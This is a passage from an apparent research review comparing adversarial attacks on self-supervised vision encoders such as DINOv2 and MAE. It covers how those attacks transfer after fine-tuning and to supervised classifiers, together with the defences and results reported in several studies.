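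Finally, results depend on which loss the attack uses. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* compares attacks that push an embedding away from its original position with attacks on the loss of the finished classifier, both with a perturbation limit of 8/255. A DINO encoder hardened with DeACL kept 73% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the embedding attack but 2% under the classifier attack, so testing only the embedding attack would have made it look robust.

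### DINOv2 and newer encoders

At the attack budgets most researchers use, undefended encoders have little robustness left to compare. Even at 1/255, PGD left all eight of Çağatan and colleagues' ResNet-50 models below 2% accuracy. The 2024 benchmark tested two sizes of DINOv2 with linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Clean accuracy ranged from 82% to 99%. PGD at 8/255 reduced it to zero every time, and the embedding attack reduced it to between 0% and 20%. Segmentation scores also fell almost to zero. The benchmark has no supervised baseline, so it doesn't show whether DINOv2 is easier to attack than a supervised encoder.

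In one recent comparison, DINOv2 was harder to attack than a supervised encoder. Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, report that white-box PGD at 8/255 always fooled detectors of AI-generated images built on CLIP or the supervised encoder Swin, but fooled those built on DINOv2 62% of the time. The encoders differ in much more than their use of labels, so this isn't a clean test of self-supervision.

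Larger encoders are not reliably more robust either. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) reports that, in a system for spotting defective products, larger DINOv2 encoders did worse than the smallest one under PGD at 8/255, even with a defence in place.

Newer encoders resist ordinary damage to images, but this is different from resisting attacks. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that the smallest DINOv2 handled blur, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale well, while plain PGD ruined its performance on every measure. Siméoni and colleagues report that, of the models they compared, DINOv3 did best on corrupted ImageNet images. They also tested it on ImageNet-Adversarial, which, despite its name, contains naturally difficult photographs rather than computed perturbations. There still seems to be no white-box comparison between DINOv3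 and a closely matched supervised model.

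## Does an attack survive a new task or fine-tuning of the encoder?

People who download DINOv2 usually add a head for their own task, and they may also fine-tune the encoder on their own images. An attacker who has only the public encoder can't inspect either change. Adding a head gives almost no protection against the attack, while fine-tuning gives a lot in some experiments and almost none in others.

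Nearly all of these experiments use untargeted attacks. The one recent targeted experiment, by Lei and colleagues, is also the hardest to interpret.

### New tasks on an unchanged encoder

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches. It produces one vector for each patch (a patch token) and one for the whole image (the class token). The untargeted attack of Pulfer and colleagues can disrupt either kind. It takes 50 PGD steps, each of which lowers the centred cosine similarity between the attacked and original embeddings. The common distortion level in their comparisons was a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 40 dB. The formula is

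$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\,\log_{10}\frac{255}{\mathrm{RMS}}$$

where RMS is the root-mean-square change in the pixel values. At 40 dB the typical change is therefore 2.55 levels out of 255, although the budget lets any single value change by 8.

The classification and segmentation heads for the smallest DINOv2 were trained on photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset. The last two attacks in this table used a head's output, and the others used only the encoder.

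| What the attack disrupts | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Class and patch tokens | 2.0% | 13.3 |
| Output of the classification head | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Output of the segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2 |

The attack on the patch tokens did nearly as much damage to each task as the attack built for that task. On the next larger DINOv2, it did slightly more damage to segmentation than the segmentation attack did (7.5 against 8.9).

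Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks built for one task transfer poorly to others. This holds for their segmentation attack but much less for their classification attack, which cut the segmentation score to 19.8. They note that the classification attack often left the outlines of objects intact and changed only the labels. Mislabeling an object, such as calling a bus a train, lowers the score even when the outline is accurate.

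Other kinds of system failed just as badly:

- **Image search.** On the easier queries in a collection of Oxford buildings, the precision of a search system built on the smallest DINOv2 fell from 82.1% to 0.6%. With the largest DINOv2 it fell from 85.2% to 7.4%.
- **Classification by caption.** CLIP's accuracy on a newer set of ImageNet-style photographs fell from 56.0% to 0.03%.
- **Captions and questions.** PaliGemma, a Google model that describes images and answers questions about them, joins an image encoder to a much larger language model. An attack on the image encoder alone cut its score for captions from 131.4 to 16.4. Three dogs on leashes became a cat eating a dead mouse. Accuracy on yes/no questions fell only from 95.9% to 76.0%, but guessing would get about half of those right.

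These attacks would be harder to use outside a laboratory, since Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that resizing or flipping the image can defeat them.

The attacks also worked best on the encoder's last layer. Disrupting the patch tokens there reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, compared with 49.9% for the same attack on the first of the twelve layers and 72.6% on the fifth. This is expected with a frozen encoder, because the heads take their input from the last layer, but fine-tuning makes that layer a less obvious choice.

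### LoRA and full fine-tuning

LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Pulfer and colleagues used a rank of 8, so B has eight columns and A has eight rows, and they applied LoRA to only two matrices in each attention layer. In a base-size vision transformer, W has 768 × 768 entries, or about 590,000, while B and A together have about 12,000. The product BA can still have large entries, but it can change W in at most eight directions. An attacker who computes gradients with the public W is therefore using an encoder close to the owner's.

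The results in the earlier table fit this description. DINOv2's accuracy under attack was 10.4% after LoRA and 92.4% after full fine-tuning. The latter is higher than the 90.5% that a linear head on what appears to be the same original encoder scored on clean images.

Knowing the owner's task helped the attacker a little. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked through an ImageNet head on the public encoder, the fully fine-tuned MAE model had an accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 87.3% when they attacked the embedding alone. For DINOv2, the two attacks gave almost the same accuracy (92.0% and 92.4%).

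Lei and colleagues obtained almost the opposite result with their targeted generator. They trained classifiers on STL-10, updating the encoder's weights as well as the head's. The classifiers gave the target's label to more than 99% of attacked images for five encoders and to 84% for the sixth, ReSSL, on average over three sets of attacker's images.

The averages obscure one large drop, on ReSSL. When the attacker's images came from CIFAR-10, success fell from 98.9% with the encoder frozen to 70.7% after fine-tuning. The experiment also leaves out four of the paper's ten encoders, the ones on which the attack had done worst on STL-10 when they were frozen.

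Lei and colleagues explain the high success rates by saying that fine-tuning hardly changes an encoder that has already converged. If so, a targeted attack should survive, and the triangle inequality shows why. Write f for the public encoder, h for the fine-tuned one, x′ for the attacked image and x_t for the target. Then

$$\lVert h(x')-h(x_t)\rVert \le \lVert f(x')-f(x_t)\rVert + \lVert h(x')-f(x')\rVert + \lVert h(x_t)-f(x_t)\rVert$$

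The first term on the right is the distance that the attacker has made small. The other two are how far fine-tuning has moved each embedding. If all three are small, the attacked image's embedding is still close to the target's, and the new head will probably give both images the same label. If fine-tuning moves the embeddings a long way, the inequality doesn't guarantee that they stay close, but the attack can still work, for example if both embeddings move together.

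Fine-tuning on STL-10 required little change to the encoders. They were pre-trained on CIFAR-10, which has nearly the same ten classes, and STL-10 has only 5,000 labelled training images. By comparison, Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. Lei and colleagues don't report the learning rate or length of their fine-tuning, so we can't tell how far the weights moved.

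Lei and colleagues write that they applied the attack to the fine-tuned model after training it, but they don't make clear whether the generator had learned from the public encoder or the fine-tuned one. If it had learned from the fine-tuned one, the attacker would have had the owner's weights, and the experiment would not measure transfer.

By contrast, the older targeted attack by Wang and colleagues succeeded only 1.1% of the time after the owner retrained every layer. The 84% to 100% range is therefore evidence that targeted attacks can survive light fine-tuning on a task close to the pre-training data. Success rates would probably be lower after heavy fine-tuning on a less similar task.

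### Attacks designed to outlast fine-tuning

An attacker who expects fine-tuning can prepare for it. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, compared the weights of several networks before and after fine-tuning and found that the later layers changed more than the early ones. Early layers mostly detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any photograph, so owners' training tends to leave them alone. The attack therefore aims at the first layer. It looks for a single perturbation δ to add to every image:

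$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert f^{1}(x+\delta)\rVert^2$$

where f¹ is the output of the first layer and the average is over ImageNet photographs. The perturbation makes the first layer respond as strongly as possible, whatever the image contains, and this drowns out the useful signal. The strongest version also trains δ on random noise of varying brightness and contrast, so that it depends less on the statistics of ImageNet. The attack is untargeted and its budget is about 13/255.

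Ban and Dong tested their attack on classifiers they had fine-tuned on ten datasets. On average, the classifiers built on a ResNet-101 trained with SimCLR got 72% of the attacked images wrong, compared with 59% for the best earlier attack. The rates were 78% and 69% for a ResNet-50, and 95% and 78% for a vision transformer trained as an MAE. All these rates include mistakes the classifiers would have made anyway, and Ban and Dong report the best of four stages of their attack's training. Results also varied widely by dataset, with rates for the ResNet-101 ranging from 11% to 95%.

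The basic version of the first-layer attack fooled the ResNet-101 on only 37% of ImageNet images, but on 67% of images in the fine-tuned tasks. The strongest earlier attack fell from 95% on ImageNet to 59% on those tasks. An attacker who tunes an attack for the best results on the public model may therefore end up with one that works less well after fine-tuning.

Ban and Dong attribute this to gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradients that the attack follows on successive images. It was 0.61 for their basic attack and close to zero for most others. If the gradients for all images point in roughly the same direction, a perturbation learned on one set of images should also work on another. This is plausible for a change of dataset, but they compare gradients on a single fixed model, so their argument explains less about a change of weights. It also fits the other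 attacks poorly, since the second-best attack on the ResNet-101's fine-tuned tasks had the lowest alignment, at 0.0008.

Longer fine-tuning did not necessarily protect the model. In a test on STL-10, accuracy under attack fell from 55% after five passes through the data to 29% after nineteen, while clean accuracy rose from 95.4% to 97.0%. This suggests that an attack does not always weaken as the encoder moves away from its public version. The extra training may have made the model depend more on patterns that the perturbation could hide.

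AdvEncoder, the untargeted attack by Zhou and colleagues, tries to survive fine-tuning in a different way, by pushing an image's embedding so far from its original class that a shifted class boundary makes no difference. An attacked image that has only just left its class can end up back inside it when fine-tuning moves the boundary. AdvEncoder trains a generator to turn a fixed random input into a single perturbation for all images, using a contrastive loss that pushes attacked embeddings away from clean ones. A second part of the loss changes the image's fine detail as much as possible, because networks rely heavily on texture.

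Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned MoCo v2+ encoders on ten classes from each of four datasets. They report that the attack still worked very well, though they plot the results without stating the numbers. Removing up to 70% of the model's weights did not stop the attack either. A visible version, a patch that covers 3% of the image, succeeded more than 90% of the time on average in their main tests.

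### The best layer depends on the encoder

Early layers are not always the right place to attack. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, computed a separate untargeted perturbation for each image, with a budget of 10/255, and let the attack choose its own layers. At layer k, they measured

$$\mathrm{ATCS}_k(x,x')=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\big(f^{k}(x)_t,\ f^{k}(x')_t\big)$$

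which is the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked versions of each token, averaged over all the tokens T. The lower the attack could push this value on the public encoder, the more often it fooled a fine-tuned copy, whichever layer it had used. An attacker can therefore compare layers without access to the fine-tuned model:

1. They attack the first layer for three steps. If the average similarity falls below 0.25, they stop there.
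2. Otherwise they start again and attack all the layers from about a third of the way up to the top, together, and note which four end with the lowest similarity.
3. They start once more from the original image and attack only those four layers.

Zheng and colleagues applied this to three vision transformers of the same size. The most vulnerable layers were the first three in the MAE encoder, around layers 7 to 9 of 12 in DINO, and the last two in AugReg, which was pretrained with labels. The table gives the share of images that the fine-tuned classifiers got wrong under Ban and Dong's first-layer attack and under the new attack, averaged over ten datasets.

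| Encoder | First-layer attack, full fine-tuning | New attack, full fine-tuning | First-layer attack, LoRA | New attack, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 94.7% | 94.8% | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| DINO | 23.0% | 88.1% | 48.7% | 94.3% |
| AugReg (labels) | 34.4% | 96.4% | 45.6% | 95.8% |

The first-layer attack was as good as the new one on MAE and poor on the other two. Ban and Dong's main results included only one transformer, an MAE, so they had tested their idea where it works best. Part of the new attack's lead must come from making a separate perturbation for each image, because an older per-image attack that targeted only the eighth layer also did well, with 82% on DINO and 94% on AugReg.

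The attack transferred from AugReg, a supervised encoder, at least as well as from the two self-supervised encoders. A fine-tuned classifier is exposed because it inherits public weights, whether or not the original training used labels.

Full fine-tuning gave some protection even against the new attack. With DINO, the error rate was 37% on house numbers, 75% on CIFAR-10 and at least 88% on the other eight datasets. House numbers look less like ImageNet photographs than most of the other datasets do, so fine-tuning may have had to change the encoder more. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the error rate on house numbers was 78%.

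An attack can also survive a new task and fine-tuning together. Zheng and colleagues attacked the public MAE encoder and tested the resulting images on systems that others had built by fine-tuning it. A segmentation system's score fell from 48.1 to 15.5. An object detector's score fell less, from 51.5 to 35.6, but in that test the attack perturbed only one region of each image.

### Why the results on full fine-tuning differ

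These are the results after full fine-tuning. The first three rows count mistakes of any kind, and the last counts only the target's label.

| Study | Attack | Budget | Fine-tuned on | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulfer and colleagues | Untargeted, final embedding | 8/255, at 40 dB | ImageNet | 8–16% |
| Ban and Dong | Untargeted, first layer | 13/255 | Ten smaller datasets | 72–95% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Untargeted, chosen layers | 10/255 | Ten smaller datasets | 88–96% |
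| Lei and colleagues | Targeted, final embedding | Not given | STL-10 | 84–100% |

MAE provides the clearest comparison because the first three studies all fine-tuned an MAE encoder. The fine-tuned classifiers got about 13% of attacked images wrong in the first study and about 95% in the other two.

The stated budgets make the attacks look more alike than they were. A perturbation that moved every pixel by the full 10/255 would be nearly four times as large as the typical change of 2.55 levels that 40 dB allows. Pulfer and colleagues also disrupted the final embedding, which depends on all the layers that fine-tuning changes, while the attacks that did well on MAE aimed at its early layers. They fine-tuned on far more data and tested on Imagenette, ten ImageNet classes chosen because they are easy to tell apart, so many of the images probably lay far from any decision boundary.

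No experiment varies these one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the difference. A related test suggests that the amount of noise isn't the only factor. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the encoder iBOT at 32 dB, a typical change of about 6 levels, and tried the images on a separately trained DINOv2. With plain PGD, DINOv2 still classified 85.5% of them correctly. With SIA, an attack that randomly transforms parts of the image while it searches, accuracy fell to 39.2% at the same level of distortion. This test measured transfer between encoders, so it can't settle what happens after fine-tuning, but a better method might also have done more damage to the fully fine-tuned models. Their 92.4% shows that full fine-tuning defeats a small, plain attack on the final embedding, but not that it makes a public encoder safe.

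*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, a larger study by Arakelyan and colleagues, supports this caution. They examined 352 models tuned from 21 families of pretrained encoders, or backbones. They simulated attackers who knew different amounts about how a model had been tuned, and built a stand-in model for each combination of known facts. They also tried a "backbone attack", which uses only the public encoder. Arakelyan (2024), a thesis titled *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* that includes the same study, reports that backbone attacks were nearly as successful as white-box attacks on the tuned models.

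Even when the average success rate is high, an attacker can't depend on any single attempt. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial image would fool a model the attacker hasn't seen. This matters most when a failed attempt would hurt the attacker, for instance by raising an alarm.

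### Fine-tuning as a defence

Ordinary fine-tuning protects a model only as a side effect. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also built AdvEncoder, set out to make fine-tuning a deliberate defence in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*.

The first tests applied existing defences to road-sign classifiers, against AdvEncoder and the first-layer attack. Under nineteen kinds of input corruption, including noise, blur and compression, AdvEncoder still succeeded on more than 40% of images even at the highest severity, and many of the corruptions ruined the classifier's accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training of the head alone didn't stop either attack from succeeding more than half the time on average, because the attacker still had the exact encoder. Pruning had little effect until it removed at least 60% of the weights, and by then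 clean accuracy had dropped by nearly 30%.

Their own method, Gen-AF, has two stages. The first trains the whole model adversarially, with a small learning rate for the encoder and a normal one for the head, so that the encoder keeps what it learned in pre-training. An extra loss term keeps the pattern of distances between images similar for clean and attacked versions. In the second stage, the owner changes the weights of one layer at a time and measures how much this hurts robustness. The owner then freezes the layers that matter most for robustness and trains the least important ones on clean images to recover some accuracy.

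In the published algorithm for Gen-AF, the owner computes the training attacks once, before training starts, instead of at every step. This saves a lot of time and may be enough against perturbations made on the public encoder, since the owner's model starts from that encoder. It is less likely to stop an attacker who obtains the final weights.

Zhou, Li and colleagues tested Gen-AF against five untargeted attacks that each add the same perturbation to every image. Across six downstream datasets and ten encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 75% under the first-layer attack and 78% under AdvEncoder. Accuracy ranged from almost 100% on road signs to 14% for one encoder on a small subset of ImageNet.

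Some of the scores are surprisingly high. On Animals-10, a defended BYOL classifier labelled 92% of images correctly under the first-layer attack, while an undefended one labelled only 83% of clean images correctly. The defence alone is unlikely to explain that gap, so the two models probably differed in some other part of their training. The averages of 75% and 78% are also well above the 62.3% that Lei, Yang and Zhang reported for Gen-AF.

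Training an encoder to resist attacks before fine-tuning also helps. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer that had been adversarially pre-trained on ImageNet. Each attack they tried succeeded on fewer than 30% of images after full fine-tuning and fewer than 45% after LoRA.

They also tried adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, using the transfer attacks as training examples, and the results depended heavily on which attack they used. A DINO classifier trained against the single first-layer perturbation labelled 98% of images correctly under that attack, but only 24% under the per-image attack. Training against the per-image attack raised accuracy under that attack to 90% and still gave 88% under the first-layer attack, but it lowered clean accuracy by about nine points. A defence that works against one shared perturbation can therefore fail against perturbations made for each image.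 Gen-AF trains on per-image attacks and may avoid this weakness, but its scores against shared, untargeted perturbations are weak evidence of how well it would resist a targeted generator.

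## Do attacks pass between self-supervised and supervised image models?

A classifier fine-tuned from a public encoder such as DINOv2 or MAE starts with weights that the attacker can download, but one trained from scratch on labels shares no weights with the encoder. An attack on the encoder can therefore transfer to the second classifier only if both networks are sensitive to the same small changes in an image. One study on small images found that they mostly aren't, but three others fooled large ImageNet classifiers using surrogates trained without labels. All four studies used only untargeted attacks.

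### Two losses on one network

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) first compared training objectives using two ResNet-18 networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 with labels and one with SimCLR's contrastive loss. They trained a new projection head for the supervised network to measure both a classification loss and a contrastive loss on each. They then attacked each network twice with a budget of 4/255, once to raise each loss, and tracked both losses over 100 steps. Each attack had only a limited effect on the loss it wasn't aimed at.

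These attacks used AutoAttack, which normally needs class scores. The paper doesn't explain how it adapted AutoAttack to a contrastive loss, but it presumably used only the gradient-based parts.

Both losses in Li and colleagues' experiment belong to the same network, so it measures transfer between objectives rather than between models. Raising the contrastive loss did less harm than expected, given that Pulfer and colleagues' label-free attack on DINOv2 ruined a classifier built on the same encoder.

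Their appendix accounts for much of the difference. They tried several label-free losses and measured classification accuracy after each attack:

| What the attack maximised | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 78.5% |
| Contrastive loss, with projection head and augmentations | 70.3% |
| Contrastive loss, with projection head only | 70.2% |
| Contrastive loss, with augmentations only | 71.1% |
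| Contrastive loss, with neither | 59.8% |
| Distance from the original embedding | 33.2% |
| Classification loss | 0.8% |

Removing either the projection head or the augmentations made no real difference, but removing both lowered the classifier's accuracy by another ten points. Replacing the contrastive loss with an objective that maximised the embedding's distance from its original position lowered accuracy by 45 points in total.

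The projection head could matter because the classifier never uses its output. An attack through the head moves the embedding in directions the head is sensitive to, which the classifier may ignore. The attack's effect must also survive the random crops and colour changes used as augmentations, which the encoder has learned to ignore. An attack on the plain distance has neither problem. The weak relationship between the two losses therefore comes largely from SimCLR's particular loss, and Li and colleagues write that the distinction between paradigms is not absolute.

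The supervised network was also bad at the contrastive task before any attack. Its contrastive loss in the plots is about 5 or more throughout, and guessing would give about 6.9 if the batches held 512 images, as they did in training. An attack therefore had little performance left to degrade.

Two years earlier, Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) reported what looks like the opposite finding in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*. They found that ordinary label-based attacks on classifiers also raised a contrastive loss, which they computed with a small two-layer network on top of the classifier's own features.

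They turned this side effect into a defence. A classifier's owner doesn't know the correct label of an incoming image, but can always compute its contrastive loss. Given a possibly attacked image x_a, the owner looks for a small correction r that brings the loss L_s back down,

$$r=\arg\min_{\lVert r\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon_v} L_s(x_a+r)$$

and then classifies x_a + r. Mao and colleagues allowed the correction twice the attacker's budget.

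With attacks at 8/255, the correction raised the accuracy of six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers by 6.6 to 9.3 points under AutoAttack but by only 0.5 to 2.3 points under 50-step PGD. On a ResNet-18 with no other defence, it raised accuracy from 0% to 34.4%. Because any extra disturbance might break a delicate perturbation, random noise was also tried as the correction, and it gave a worse trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

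The two findings are compatible. Mao and colleagues found that attacked images had a higher contrastive loss than clean images. Li and colleagues found that the rise was small compared with the rise from directly attacking the contrastive objective. Mao and colleagues also used twice the budget on CIFAR-10, mostly on adversarially trained networks.

An attacker can also loosen the link on purpose. Mao and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the defence and maximises

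$$L_c(x_a,y)-\lambda L_s(x_a)$$

where L_c is the classification loss, so that λ sets how hard the attack tries to keep the contrastive loss low. On one of the six classifiers, the plain attack (λ = 0) left 52.4% accuracy, and the correction raised this to 54.6%. At λ = 4, accuracy was 60.8% with or without the correction. The attacker gave up about eight points of damage and in return made the defence useless. Mao and colleagues count that as a win for the defence, which is fair, but it also means that an attack can fool a classifier without leaving behind a contrastive loss that the owner can exploit.

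Their contrastive features came from the classifier's own backbone, so anything that disturbs the backbone is likely to disturb both outputs. A separate self-supervised network would be a better test of transfer. *Using Multiple Self-Supervised Tasks Improves Model Robustness* (Lawhon, Mao and Yang, 2022) came closer to this by adding two more tasks, each with its own backbone. One task was to predict how far an image had been rotated, and the other was to fill in its missing centre. Correcting images with the contrastive loss alone raised accuracy under attack from 63.9% to 65.3%. Adding the other two tasks raised it to 65.6%, but the extra 0.3 points is within the paper's standard error of up to 0.4, so the separate networks did almost nothing more to undo the attack.

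### From one encoder to another

The second experiment by Li and colleagues does test transfer between models, using six CIFAR-10 classifiers. Three were supervised networks (a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3). The other three were linear heads on encoders, one trained with SimCLR, one as a masked autoencoder and one as a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. They attacked each classifier through its classification loss and tried the resulting images on the other five.

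Attacks passed easily among the three supervised networks but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues concluded that the training method affects transfer much more than the architecture does. They say this supports their theory that the fragile patterns an attack exploits are shortcuts tied to one training method.

The paper presents these results as a grid of colours, on a scale from roughly 10% to 80% accuracy, with no numbers in the cells. "Easily" and "poorly" therefore can't be converted into exact rates to compare with another study's. The colours also show the classifier's accuracy, not the attack's success rate. The contrastive classifier probably got about a fifth of clean images wrong (the appendix gives 78.5% accuracy for what seems to be the same kind of encoder), so its accuracy can look somewhat reduced even when an attack has had no effect.

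The comparison between contrastive and supervised training is the most informative because the architectures are similar. The main text describes both networks as ResNet-50s, but the appendix lists only a ResNet-18 for contrastive learning, so they may not match exactly. The masked autoencoder was a very small vision transformer, and the diffusion model was a U-Net, which shrinks an image and then expands it again. When an attack fails to transfer between one of these and a supervised ResNet, the difference in architecture could explain the failure as much as the difference in training.

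Li and colleagues tested three supervised networks but only one self-supervised network of each kind, so their grid can't show whether attacks would have transferred any better between two contrastive encoders. Pulfer and colleagues found that attacks mostly failed to transfer between separately trained self-supervised encoders. If the same was true of Li and colleagues' encoders, the poor results may reflect a general difficulty in transferring attacks from self-supervised encoders more than a barrier between them and supervised models.

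Every attack in this experiment went through a head trained on labels. The results therefore measure how attacks on a finished classifier transfer when its encoder was trained without labels. The experiment didn't test attacks on the embedding alone.

### Surrogates trained without labels

Several researchers have built surrogates without labels because an attacker may not have a good supervised model to practise on. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) considered an attacker who can't query the victim or download a pretrained model and has at most 20 images from two classes.

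A classifier trained on 20 images simply memorises them. Li, Guo and Chen trained an autoencoder instead. They either rotated each image or cut it into four tiles and shuffled them, and trained the network to restore the original:

$$\min\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert D(E(T(x_i)))-x_i\rVert^2$$

Here T is the rotation or shuffle, E the encoder and D the decoder. To restore an image, the network has to learn something about what is in it.

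The attack makes the autoencoder's output less like the original image and more like images from the other class. A second stage then pushes the encoder's internal features further in the direction the first stage found. The surrogate is trained without labels, but the attacker still has to know which images belong to the other class.

The attacked images were tested on eight ImageNet classifiers with a noise budget of 0.1 of the pixel range, or about 25/255. This is a large budget, more than six times the one used in the CIFAR-10 experiments. The figures are the classifiers' average accuracy, so a lower figure means a better attack.

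| Surrogate | Training images | Labels in training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 20 | Yes | 81.3% |
| Plain autoencoder | 20 | No | 57.8% |
| Autoencoder, shuffled tiles | 20 | No | 46.0% |
| Autoencoder, rotation | 20 | No | 45.4% |
| Autoencoder that outputs examples of the image's class | 20 | Yes | 31.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | Yes | 36.3% |

With so few images, the label-free surrogates were far better than an ordinary classifier. They were worse than a ResNet-50 trained on the full dataset, though not by a huge margin given how little data they had. Labels still helped when the training method prevented memorisation, since the best surrogate was an autoencoder that used them.

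Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, improved the label-free version by attacking the surrogate while it trained:

1. They take a single gradient step, within 2/255, that makes the autoencoder worse at restoring the image.
2. They train it to restore both the clean and the attacked image.
3. They also train it to give the two versions similar internal features.

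The idea is that a slightly robust surrogate relies less on features specific to that model, so attacks on it transfer better to other models. The final attack needs no labels because it only increases the error of the restored image.

At the same budget of 0.1, this attack cut the average accuracy of seven convolutional ImageNet classifiers from 43.7% to 24.8% with shuffled tiles, and from 43.3% to 26.9% with rotation. Four vision transformers were more resistant, averaging 43.4% accuracy with shuffled tiles and 41.1% with rotation.

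Malik and colleagues also trained a single autoencoder on 79,000 paintings. With shuffled tiles, attacks from that surrogate reduced the average accuracy of the seven convolutional classifiers to 33.4%. The surrogate learned from paintings and the classifiers from photographs, so an attack can transfer from a self-supervised model to a supervised one even when the two share no training images.

A budget of 25/255 usually produces visible noise. The strongest evidence at a smaller budget comes from Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*. Their attack, dSVA, trains a generator G on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs to disrupt the features of DINO, MAE or both, with a budget of 10/255. Leaving out one refinement, the loss for both together is

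$$\min_{G}\ \tfrac12\cos\big(F_D(x),F_D(x')\big)+\tfrac12\cos\big(F_M(x),F_M(x')\big)$$

where x′ is the altered image, and F_D and F_M are features from inside DINO and MAE. The refinement is to give more weight to the parts of the image that each encoder pays most attention to.

The features come from the second-to-last layer. Transfer improved with depth up to that layer, then dropped at the final one, which is probably the most specialised for the encoder's own training task. Wu and colleagues also found that disrupting the vectors a transformer uses to decide which patches influence one another worked better than disrupting a layer's whole output. They chose DINO over DINOv2 because DINOv2 was trained on a far larger dataset, which would have made the comparison with other surrogates unfair.

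They tested the images on 12 ImageNet classifiers and compared dSVA with earlier attacks, including two other generator methods, CDA and BIA. These are the shares of images that fooled five of the classifiers, with the average over all 12:

| Surrogate and attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | Swin-B | MaxViT | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, dSVA | 87% | 58% | 83% | 33% | 21% | 65% |
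| MAE, dSVA | 94% | 78% | 86% | 47% | 32% | 66% |
| DINO and MAE, dSVA | 97% | 82% | 95% | 60% | 41% | 79% |
| Supervised transformer, CDA | 93% | 74% | 90% | 62% | 33% | 76% |
| Supervised transformer, BIA | 53% | 22% | 34% | 9% | 6% | 26% |
| Supervised ResNet-152, BIA | 95% | 93% | 86% | 22% | 17% | 53% |

The joint attack on DINO and MAE also fooled six adversarially trained classifiers on 52% to 89% of images. This shows that attacks on self-supervised encoders can transfer to supervised classifiers on a large scale without an enormous budget.

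### Why the results differ

The choice of attack probably explains much of the difference in results. In the last table, CDA and BIA both train a generator on the same kind of supervised transformer, but one fooled the 12 classifiers 76% of the time and the other 26%. If changing the attack can shift the success rate by 50 points, a poor result with one attack is weak evidence that two networks have nothing in common. AutoAttack is designed to find the weaknesses of the network it is run on, and nothing in its design helps the result transfer to other networks. The three studies that found successful transfer all used attacks designed to transfer.

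The ImageNet results also undercut the claim that training matters much more than architecture. With a supervised ResNet-152 as the surrogate, BIA fooled the supervised transformer PiT-B on only 11% of images. With DINO, a transformer trained without labels, as the surrogate, dSVA fooled the convolutional VGG-16 on 87%, even though the two models differ in both training method and architecture. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the attacks and victims differ, but it shows that attacks can transfer poorly between two supervised models. Li and colleagues used only convolutional networks for their three supervised models, which left out the pairs where transfer was most likely to fail.

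Whether a self-supervised or a supervised surrogate works better seems to depend on the attack. Wu and colleagues found that dSVA did worse on every victim with a supervised transformer than with DINO or MAE of the same size, and concluded that supervised surrogates limit attackers. But they had designed dSVA around the features of self-supervised transformers, and CDA with a supervised transformer beat dSVA with either DINO or MAE alone. dSVA with DINO and MAE together beat CDA by only four points on average, and it used two surrogates to CDA's one. Matching the victim's architecture also helped a great deal. BIA, for example, scored 93% from one ResNet to another.

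Differences in perturbation budget must account for some of the disagreement, though it is hard to say how much. The successful studies allowed changes of 10/255 or about 25/255, against 4/255 for Li and colleagues. Even a modest change in budget can have a large effect. When Li, Guo and Chen attacked a commercial system that recognises celebrities, cutting the budget from 0.1 to 0.08 raised its accuracy from 15.4% to 33.7%. But 4/255 was enough for attacks to transfer among the three supervised networks on CIFAR-10, so the small budget can't by itself explain why attacks transferred less well between self-supervised and supervised networks. Some pairs of networks may, however, need a larger budget than others before attacks transfer.

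The quality of the surrogate encoders is a more likely explanation for the conflicting results than shared training data, which both studies had. Li and colleagues trained all their networks on CIFAR-10, and both encoders in the dSVA experiments had learned from ImageNet, like their victims. But the dSVA encoders, DINO and MAE, are full-sized transformers trained on more than a million photographs. The masked autoencoder in the CIFAR-10 study was tiny, and its contrastive encoder appears to have reached only 78.5% accuracy, compared with 92.7% for the larger SimCLR network that Gupta and colleagues trained. A poor encoder may depend on patterns that better networks don't use. Small images alone don't prevent transfer, since Lei and colleagues' targeted attack transferred from SimCLR to the label-trained SupCon almost every time on CIFAR-10.

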